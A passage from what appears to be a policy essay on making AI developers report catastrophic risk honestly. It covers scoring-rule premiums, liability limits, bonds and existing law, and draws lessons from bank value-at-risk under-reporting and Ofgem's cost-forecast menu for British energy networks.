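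Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which suggests that it expects to lose little from a short one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A developer would earn money from the model during the wait, but could no longer keep its best model to itself.

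### Penalties in current law

American penalties for misleading the authorities are far smaller than the savings at stake. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of what a developer in the opening example saves by reporting a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%.

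New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits may matter more than the fines, because an auditor who found an internal memo with a risk estimate of 2% would have evidence against a developer that had told the government 0.5%.

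The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. At third-quarter revenue rates, 3% of annual revenue is about $1.2 billion for OpenAI, $2 billion for Anthropic and $15 billion for Alphabet. A $2 billion fine would outweigh a $500 million saving if the developer had more than a 25% chance of paying it.

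But a regulator would struggle to prove that a probability was false. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could probably find a respectable expert to defend an estimate of 0.5%.

Also, none of these laws appears to require a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires thresholds and assessments, which can be in words. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, and it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The accompanying code of practice calls for estimates of both, but these can be qualitative. An indemnity law would therefore have to both require developers to report a probability and penalize them for lying about it.

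### How limited liability changes the report

When a developer can't pay the penalty for a false report, the agency loses money and the developer's best report changes. Suppose the agency uses the logarithmic rule with a reward scale of $890 billion and can collect at most $228 billion from the developer. A developer that reported a 77% risk would owe that much after a catastrophe. If it reported a lower risk, it would owe more than it had, so a catastrophe would cost it $228 billion whether it had reported 50%, 1% or zero. In a year without a catastrophe, a lower report brings a better score and a smaller premium, so the developer does best by reporting zero.

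To prevent this, the agency must be able to collect more than it would ever charge a developer that behaved as intended. Let A be the most it can collect. A developer that believes the risk is p and reports zero pays no premium and loses p × A on average. If it reports its best figure r instead, it loses p × b × (−ln r) on average after a catastrophe. It also pays the premium and loses a little on its score in quiet years, and with the shading formula for rare events these two add up to about p × b. Reporting zero is therefore the worse choice only if

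A > b × (1 − ln r)

For a developer that believes the risk is 1% and reports 0.9%, A must be about $5.1 trillion, although that developer would owe only $4.2 trillion. If its report had a weight of 1/20 in its premium, A would need to be about $255 billion, which is still more than Anthropic's $228 billion. If the report had full weight and the agency could collect only $228 billion, the best the agency could do is choose a much smaller reward scale, and the developer would then report about 0.25%.

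A company's market value doesn't help much. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares, but the shares would fall steeply after a catastrophe that its own system caused.

### Money that outlasts the developer

The surest way to protect the payment from a developer's bankruptcy is to collect the money before any catastrophe. The developer could place $20 billion of government bonds with a trustee and forfeit them after a catastrophe, whatever else happened to the company. If investors expect 10% a year on the developer's capital and the bonds pay 4%, tying up $20 billion costs $1.2 billion a year. That is six times the $200 million the developer would lose in an average year from a retention of that size at a 1% annual risk.

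Under a surety bond, a bank or an insurer pays if the developer can't. This ties up less of the developer's money, but it works only if the guarantor survives. The largest liability policies are around $10 billion, and Trout expects insurers to have to pool their capacity to cover AI catastrophes at all. A surety bond also protects the agency's finances more than it encourages the developer to be honest, because a bankrupt developer still loses no more than it owns and the guarantor bears the rest. As with private insurance, the guarantor would need its own estimate of the risk before its charges could deter a false report.

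A parent guarantee is better in this respect, because the company that would have to pay also controls the developer. Alphabet could guarantee the debts of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. A rule requiring such guarantees would stop any corporate group from putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Anthropic and OpenAI have no richer parent to provide a guarantee.

The retrospective premiums under the Price-Anderson Act rely on the other operators instead. The operator of a large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, operators owe up to about $158 million for each reactor in the country, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set these per-reactor charges in 2023 and adjusts them for inflation every five years. With about 95 reactors, the two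 layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators must also show every year that they could pay an instalment, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit, money in escrow or their financial statements.

If five AI developers each owed $20 billion on the same timetable, each would pay about $3 billion a year, which the largest could afford at present. But the fund would lose a fifth of its money if one developer couldn't pay, compared with about 1% if the payment for one of 95 reactors were missed. The developer that caused the catastrophe is the most likely to fail. The others might fail too if customers abandoned AI or governments banned it, whereas nuclear operators can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another operator's plant.

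None of these arrangements works if the catastrophe destroys the state, because a trustee, a guarantor and a group of solvent rivals are useful only while courts can order payment and banks can make it. If the developer's owners were dead, they would lose nothing more by forfeiting a deposit. Only payments made before the catastrophe, such as premiums and fines based on peers' reports, can influence a developer that expects such a disaster.

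### How little quiet years reveal

A long record without a catastrophe would do little to help an agency catch false reports. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%, and if it is 0.5%, the chance is 95%. If an agency initially thought the two figures equally likely, it would still give the higher one a probability of 48.7% after ten quiet years. It would need almost 600 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Pooling the records of five similar developers would cut this to about 120 years, but only if their risks were independent and never changed, and developers replace their models every few months.

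Even a catastrophe in the first year would not show which figure was right. The agency would raise the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 67%, and a developer that had reported 0.5% could reasonably blame bad luck.

Because evidence arrives slowly, honest mistakes also go uncorrected. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A scoring rule would get such a developer to report its true estimate, but that estimate would be too low. Trout expects insurers to make up for the shortage of data partly by modelling how an accident could happen, as nuclear insurers have.

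### Scoring forecasts of smaller incidents

Incidents that happen every year provide evidence much faster. Suppose the agency counts every case in which a developer's system causes at least $1 million of damage, and wants to know whether to expect 10 a year or 20. If the true rate is 20 and the incidents are independent, a single year's count will typically be almost 50 times as likely under a rate of 20 as under a rate of 10.

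The payments also shrink. Suppose the agency treats 20 incidents a year as a sign of a 1% risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, so each forecast incident adds $50 million to the premium. It also charges the developer $12.5 million times the square of the difference between its forecast and the actual count. A developer that expects 20 incidents will forecast 18, by the same calculation as for the quadratic rule. The charge averages about $300 million a year, which the agency could return as a fixed sum. A year with 30 incidents would cost the developer $1.8 billion, about ten days of Anthropic's revenue. The count would reach 30 about once in 50 years.

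Like Weil's punitive damages, all of this depends on a known relationship between small incidents and catastrophes, and it fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events larger than x is proportional to x to the power −α. If α is 0.66, then 20 incidents a year above $1 million imply a yearly risk of about 1% for a loss above $100 billion. The risk is 6% if α is 0.5 and 0.02% if it is 1. After ten years and 200 incidents, the agency would know α well enough to put the risk between roughly 0.3% and 3%. Even that estimate assumes the same power law holds for losses up to a hundred thousand times larger than the smallest incidents, and nobody has data on AI losses near $100 billion.

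Someone other than the developer would have to count the incidents, because the developer could save money by not reporting one. In a bad year, the 30th incident raises the charge by nearly $290 million, while California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. Developers would also argue about which incidents their systems had caused.

If an independent body could count incidents reliably, the agency might not need a forecast. It could charge $50 million per incident, and a developer with 20 incidents a year would pay the same $1 billion without making an estimate. A forecast would add only what the developer knew about the coming year, for example that its next model was likely to behave worse than its last.

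## What banks and utilities did when their own estimates set their costs

Since 1996, international banking rules have let large banks use their own estimates of trading risk to calculate how much capital they must hold, and have penalised banks whose losses exceed those estimates too often. From 2005, the regulator of Britain's energy networks offered companies a menu of payments meant to make an honest cost forecast the most profitable one. In both cases, firms could gain from a false estimate and easily afford the penalty for it. Their behaviour is a better guide to what an AI developer might do than that of students in experiments with a few dollars at stake.

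### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors do. Banks generally find it more expensive than borrowing, so they prefer to hold less of it. The Basel Committee, the group of banking supervisors that writes the international rules, wants banks with riskier trading to hold more.

Under the rules, banks measure that risk by value-at-risk, or VaR, which each bank calculates with its own model. A bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. To find the capital it needs, the bank converts this to a ten-day loss, usually by multiplying by √10, and multiplies the result by 3. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $50 million needs about $474 million of capital against its trading. If it reports $40 million, it needs only about $379 million.

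Regulators call a day on which the bank loses more than its VaR an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, and regulators take no action over four or fewer. A bank with five to nine enters a "yellow zone", where the multiplier rises above 3 and the bank must show that its model is sound. At ten exceptions, the multiplier reaches 4 and the regulator may stop the bank from using its model.

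This test is fairly powerful. If daily losses followed a normal distribution, a bank that understated its VaR by 20% would average nearly eight exceptions a year and have about a 90% chance of at least five. But the penalty is mild and comes late. The bank saves 20% of the capital from the start. If its exceptions later raise its multiplier to the maximum of 4, it needs capital of 3.2 times its true ten-day VaR (4 × 0.8), while an honest bank needs 3 times. Even at the maximum multiplier, a bank that understated its VaR by 25% would need no more capital than an honest one, though it would still face extra scrutiny.

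### Honest on average, wrong when capital was scarce

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from the published reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 observations from 2002 to 2013, each covering one bank for one quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so accurate estimates should have produced an average of 0.63 exceptions per quarter, but the banks averaged 0.54. Judged only on their overall record, the banks would have seemed honest and slightly too cautious.

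Most of the exceptions came during the financial crisis. The banks averaged 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. Exceptions were also concentrated in banks short of capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation relative to its assets, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the overall average. Begley and colleagues estimate, using some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

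A poor model also produces exceptions, so the researchers had to separate bad modelling from deliberate under-reporting. Counting exceptions instead of looking at the size of the VaR solves part of the problem, because a weak bank may well take more risk, but if it reports that risk accurately, its VaR rises too and it still has only one exception in a hundred days. The researchers also compared each bank with its own average, so a permanently bad model would not affect the result, and allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

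That leaves the possibility that some banks were unprepared for the crisis, so their models got worse just as their capital ran low. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks with three and four exceptions in the past three quarters, whose models are probably about equally good. A bank with three can expect about one more in the next quarter, which would leave it just below the yellow zone, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four already expects to enter the yellow zone and has less to lose from another exception.

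Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those above the line averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 averaged by those below it. When the researchers moved the line to artificial points, they found no meaningful difference. Low equity was also more strongly linked to exceptions at banks with large trading businesses and at banks whose share price had just fallen, which had the most to gain from saving capital.

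Some doubt remains, partly because only 24 bank-quarters fell above the line, compared with 392 below it. The comparison also includes banks with six or seven recent exceptions, whose models may really have been worse than those of banks with two. The result also depends heavily on data from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their controls for bank and quarter, they could no longer distinguish the effect of equity from zero.

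Deliberate under-reporting seems a more likely explanation than a few weak banks entering the crisis with outdated models. The effect survived when the researchers dropped all of 2007, the year in which old models would have been most misleading, and it appeared in 70% of the banks when each was examined separately. But nearly all the evidence for deliberate under-reporting comes from a single crisis, so perhaps banks do it only when capital is very scarce.

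### How a bank can lower its estimate without lying

A bank doesn't have to invent a figure, because the rules allow several ways of calculating one. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, recorded the methods of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and estimated how much each choice changed the reported risk:

| Choice | Effect on reported risk |
|---|---|
| Generating random market scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation) instead of using another method, such as replaying past ones | 10% higher |
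| Scaling up a one-day loss instead of calculating a ten-day loss directly | 13% higher |
| Using more than the required one year of past data | 50% higher |

These are the researchers' most conservative estimates. Outside volatile periods, banks that used the softer methods did not have frequent exceptions, so they saved capital without incurring a penalty. Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. But they were also less likely to calculate the ten-day loss directly, even though the researchers estimate that doing so would have lowered their reported risk. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the journal version of the paper, adds that banks with a softer simulation method reported less market risk but bore more.

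A regulator would find it hard to call any of these choices dishonest. An AI developer would have even more freedom, because there is no standard method for estimating catastrophe risk and no past data to apply one to.

Banks also use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and those estimates set the capital they hold against loans. Defaults take much longer to appear than trading losses, so mistakes are harder to detect. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, cited by Begley and colleagues, found that banks' models systematically underestimated the credit risk in their loans. According to Mariathasan and colleagues, Plosser and Santos found that highly indebted banks lowered their capital requirements with risk estimates that contained little information about loan prices. Mariathasan and colleagues also describe a study that found European banks reduced their projected loan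 losses by changing models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests.

Regulators have since reduced the influence of banks' own estimates. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided that a bank's models for credit and market risk could not lower its risk weights below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. For operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, it replaced the existing approaches with one standard formula. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed that large American banks stop using their own models for credit and operational risk, though not for market risk.

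A similar floor would limit what a developer could save. If outsiders' estimates implied a premium of $1 billion, the developer's report could reduce it by at most $275 million. But the developer would still have the same reason to understate its risk until its premium reached the floor.

Regulators have been less successful with penalties. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, compared the Basel penalties with those that would make honest reporting a bank's best choice in a theoretical model, and concluded that the Basel penalties give banks only weak incentives to improve their risk models. The penalties seem to be designed for banks that are more cautious than real ones. After a 2013 change in American rules meant to capture market risk better, American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions. Sizova also warns that the later Basel III rules halve the penalties, which may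 encourage more under-reporting.

### A menu that rewarded honest cost forecasts

The companies that run Britain's electricity and gas networks are regional monopolies, so the regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. It gives each company an allowance for its total spending over several years and lets the company keep part of whatever it doesn't spend. This rewards efficiency, but it also gives every company a reason to forecast high costs and then keep part of the unspent allowance. Ofgem introduced the Information Quality Incentive to address this problem.

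The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem's decisions, describes the scheme Ofgem used for local electricity networks from 2015. Ofgem made its own estimate of each company's efficient costs and compared the company's forecast with it. The company's allowance was a weighted average of the two, 75% Ofgem's estimate and 25% the company's forecast. A lower forecast gave the company a larger share of any underspending or overspending and a larger upfront payment, while a high forecast brought an upfront charge.

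Suppose Ofgem estimates a company's efficient costs at £100 million. The last two columns give the company's total gain or loss, in millions of pounds, if it goes on to spend £100 million or £120 million:

| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share of any difference | Upfront payment | Total if it spends 100 | Total if it spends 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | 3.1 | 1.5 | −11.6 |
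| 100 | 100 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 | −10.3 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 0.1 | 1.5 | −9.6 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | −1.8 | 0.7 | −9.3 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | −3.9 | −0.6 | −9.6 |

In each column of the table, a company does best by forecasting honestly. A company that expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £130 million gets an allowance of £107.5 million, underspends it by £7.5 million and keeps 45% of that, or £3.4 million. Without the upfront payments, this would be its best choice, but the upfront charge of £3.9 million turns the gain into a small loss.

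Ofgem's menu works much like the insurance contracts with different retentions. A company that expects low costs wants to keep a large share of any saving, and one that expects high costs wants to bear as little of any overspending as possible. Ofgem offered the large share only to companies that forecast low costs.

The menu also has the weakness of the quadratic scoring rule, since a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. The loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, and in the 2015 version a forecast that is 10% too high costs the company only £0.25 million for every £100 million it spends. Menus in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, show that an earlier version for transmission networks was half as strict. They also include a version twice as strict, which Ofgem considered for later use. The table gives the cost of an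 exaggerated forecast to a company that expects to spend £100 million, when Ofgem's estimate is the same:

| Exaggeration | Transmission menu | 2015 menu for local networks | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.13 million | £0.25 million | £0.5 million |
| 15% | £0.28 million | £0.56 million | £1.1 million |
| 20% | £0.5 million | £1 million | £2 million |
| 30% | £1.1 million | £2.3 million | £4.5 million |

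In theory these small losses are enough to discourage exaggeration, because the menu already cancels any gain from it. This holds only if the company cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate.

### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

Ofgem used the menu in its first RIIO (revenue, incentives, innovation and outputs) price controls, which began in 2013 for transmission and gas networks and in 2015 for local electricity networks. Partway through, most companies were on course to spend much less than they had forecast. In the 2018 slides, the gap between forecasts and expected costs ranges from 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and the group of companies.

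The companies were also spending less than their allowances, even though Ofgem had set these below many of the forecasts. Gas distribution companies expected to underspend by 12% and electricity transmission companies by 4% to 12%, according to two annual reports Ofgem published in 2017. Consumers received part of the savings, but shareholders also benefited. *Electricity networks* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that electricity networks expected an average return of 9.2% a year above inflation, including 1.2 percentage points from underspending. The National Audit Office's summary of its findings lists cost budgets that were "set too high" among the reasons consumers had paid too much.

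Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), a consultation on the next price controls, proposed dropping the menu, mainly because Ofgem's cost estimates were not fully independent of the companies' forecasts. Ofgem needed information from the companies to make those estimates, so a company that submitted a higher forecast might raise the estimate Ofgem would judge it against.

The menu stops rewarding honest forecasts if a company's forecast has even a little influence on Ofgem's own estimate. In the 2015 version, a company that expects to spend £100 million gains roughly 60 pence for each pound added to Ofgem's estimate. If it forecasts £110 million, it loses £0.25 million through the menu, so the exaggeration pays if it raises Ofgem's estimate by more than about £0.4 million. If Ofgem's estimate rose by a tenth of every exaggeration, the company would gain most by forecasting about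 12% too much. An AI developer would have the same incentive to misreport if outside experts took its report into account in their own estimates.

Ofgem had other reasons too. Companies might dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and so forecast high costs to avoid any risk of overspending. The menu was complicated, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts. Even under the stricter versions it had tested, a forecast 15% above a company's actual costs would bring a penalty of only about 1% of spending.

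The final decision, Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), records some disagreement. One network company thought the menu had produced better outcomes than no incentive at all. Some respondents argued that it would have had more influence if Ofgem had shown companies the details earlier. This objection is reasonable, since a company can't respond to payments it doesn't know about, but Ofgem believed that earlier publication would not have solved the underlying problems. Utility Week (2019) reported that the University of Exeter's energy policy group had accused local electricity networks of using the menu to "game the system". SP Energy Networks replied that the menu had flaws but was better than the alternative.

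Ofgem had also changed the terms for local electricity networks after they submitted their plans. Under the original terms, a company that matched Ofgem's estimate and then spent that amount would have received no extra reward. Every company's forecast was above Ofgem's estimate, so Ofgem made the terms more generous to let the best performers still earn something. Ofgem estimated the cost to consumers at about £290 million. British Gas objected in its appeal that the change could not improve plans that had already been submitted. Raising every upfront payment by the same amount doesn't change which forecast is best for a company to submit, but it may have taught companies that the terms could be revised.

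### Whether the companies exaggerated or became more efficient

A gap between forecast and actual spending doesn't prove that the forecast was dishonest. The price controls let companies keep around half of what they saved, to encourage them to look for savings. *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancy CEPA, found that most companies were underspending while generally improving their service. CEPA took this as a sign that they had become more efficient.

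CEPA also found that luck and misjudged allowances played a part. Labour and material prices rose less than expected, adding 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to returns in transmission and gas distribution. Some power stations that would have needed new connections were delayed or cancelled. Ofgem had based the allowances for replacing iron gas mains on an expensive method that the safety regulator no longer required. Ofgem noted that winter weather also reduced gas companies' spending on emergencies and repairs.

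An honest forecast should already include the savings a company expects to make, so efficiency can explain the gap only if companies became more efficient than they had expected. That could easily happen to one company, but it is less likely to happen to nearly all of them. Cheap materials and mild winters, however, affect many companies at once and can make a whole group of honest forecasts look too high. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each cause explains, though Ofgem acknowledged that part of it could be genuine efficiency.

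The evidence from energy networks is weaker than the evidence from banks. Begley and colleagues could compare different banks in the same quarter and the same bank at different times, while Ofgem had only one round of forecasts for each sector and results for half of a price control period. Ofgem's data are good evidence that the menu didn't prevent large errors, but much weaker evidence that companies made those errors on purpose.

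Ofgem replaced the menu with two simpler arrangements. Under the first, a company kept a larger share of any underspending if Ofgem could check more of its costs. Ofgem set a rate of 50% for costs it could estimate independently and 15% for the rest, then applied the cost-weighted average to the whole company. A company that inflated its allowance by £10 million would keep £4.3 million if Ofgem could check 80% of its costs, and £2.2 million if it could check only 20%. This gives the companies whose forecasts are hardest to check less reason to inflate them, but also less reward for real savings.

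Under the second arrangement, Ofgem rewarded or penalised each company for the quality of its plan, by up to 2% of its allowed spending. Results in the first round ranged from a £64.1 million penalty for National Grid's electricity transmission business to a £21.8 million reward for a Scottish transmission company, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024). Some companies asked for the old menu back, but Ofgem kept the newer scheme in a revised form. The economics consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem retained that approach in its final decisions for the next price controls.

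### Daily tests and tests once a century

A bank's estimate of its trading risk gets about 250 tests a year. Suppose a bank reports a loss that it should exceed on one day in a hundred, but it actually exceeds that loss on two. It understates its risk by half, as does a developer that reports a 0.5% risk when it believes 1%. The bank would have about five exceptions in a year and a 56% chance of entering the yellow zone. The developer's estimate would get only one test a year, so it would need 250 years to get as many tests as the bank's estimate gets in one year.

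Ofgem can compare each network company's cost forecast with what the company spent, but only one total matters for each price control, which lasts five to eight years. Because prices and weather affect the whole industry, Ofgem may learn little more from ten companies' results than from one company's.

The quiet years before the financial crisis were misleading. From 2002 to 2006, banks had only one-seventh of the exceptions (losses larger than they had estimated) that accurate estimates would have produced. A regulator might reasonably have thought they were overstating their risk. Within two years, some of them had far too many exceptions. An agency that insured AI catastrophes would probably have only quiet years as evidence.

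A dollar was also worth more to a bank when it urgently needed capital, but the penalty schedule did not change. Such a bank had more to gain from a low estimate today and less reason to worry about a higher requirement next year. A developer running out of cash could have the same incentive to underestimate its risk. Begley and colleagues suggest that regulators raise the penalty when a bank, or the whole banking sector, is short of capital. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks, to separate under-reporting from shocks that hit every bank. An AI agency could adopt the first suggestion, but the second would be of little use because in almost every year no developer would have a catastrophe.

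The bank evidence also gives some support to larger rewards. Banks that still had a good chance of staying out of the yellow zone averaged only 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, less than half the expected number. They seem to have been careful when another exception could cost them something. So firms respond to penalties they can afford, at least when the test comes soon and the extra cost of failing it is clear. An agency can increase a penalty by law, but catastrophes would still be too rare to test the forecasts.

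Random audits might expose some false reports before a loss occurs. Apart from audits, the closest equivalent to a bank's daily test would be the yearly count of smaller incidents. If a developer expected 20 of these a year, the agency would have eight times as many events to check as bank regulators, who expect 2.5 exceptions a year from an accurate bank.
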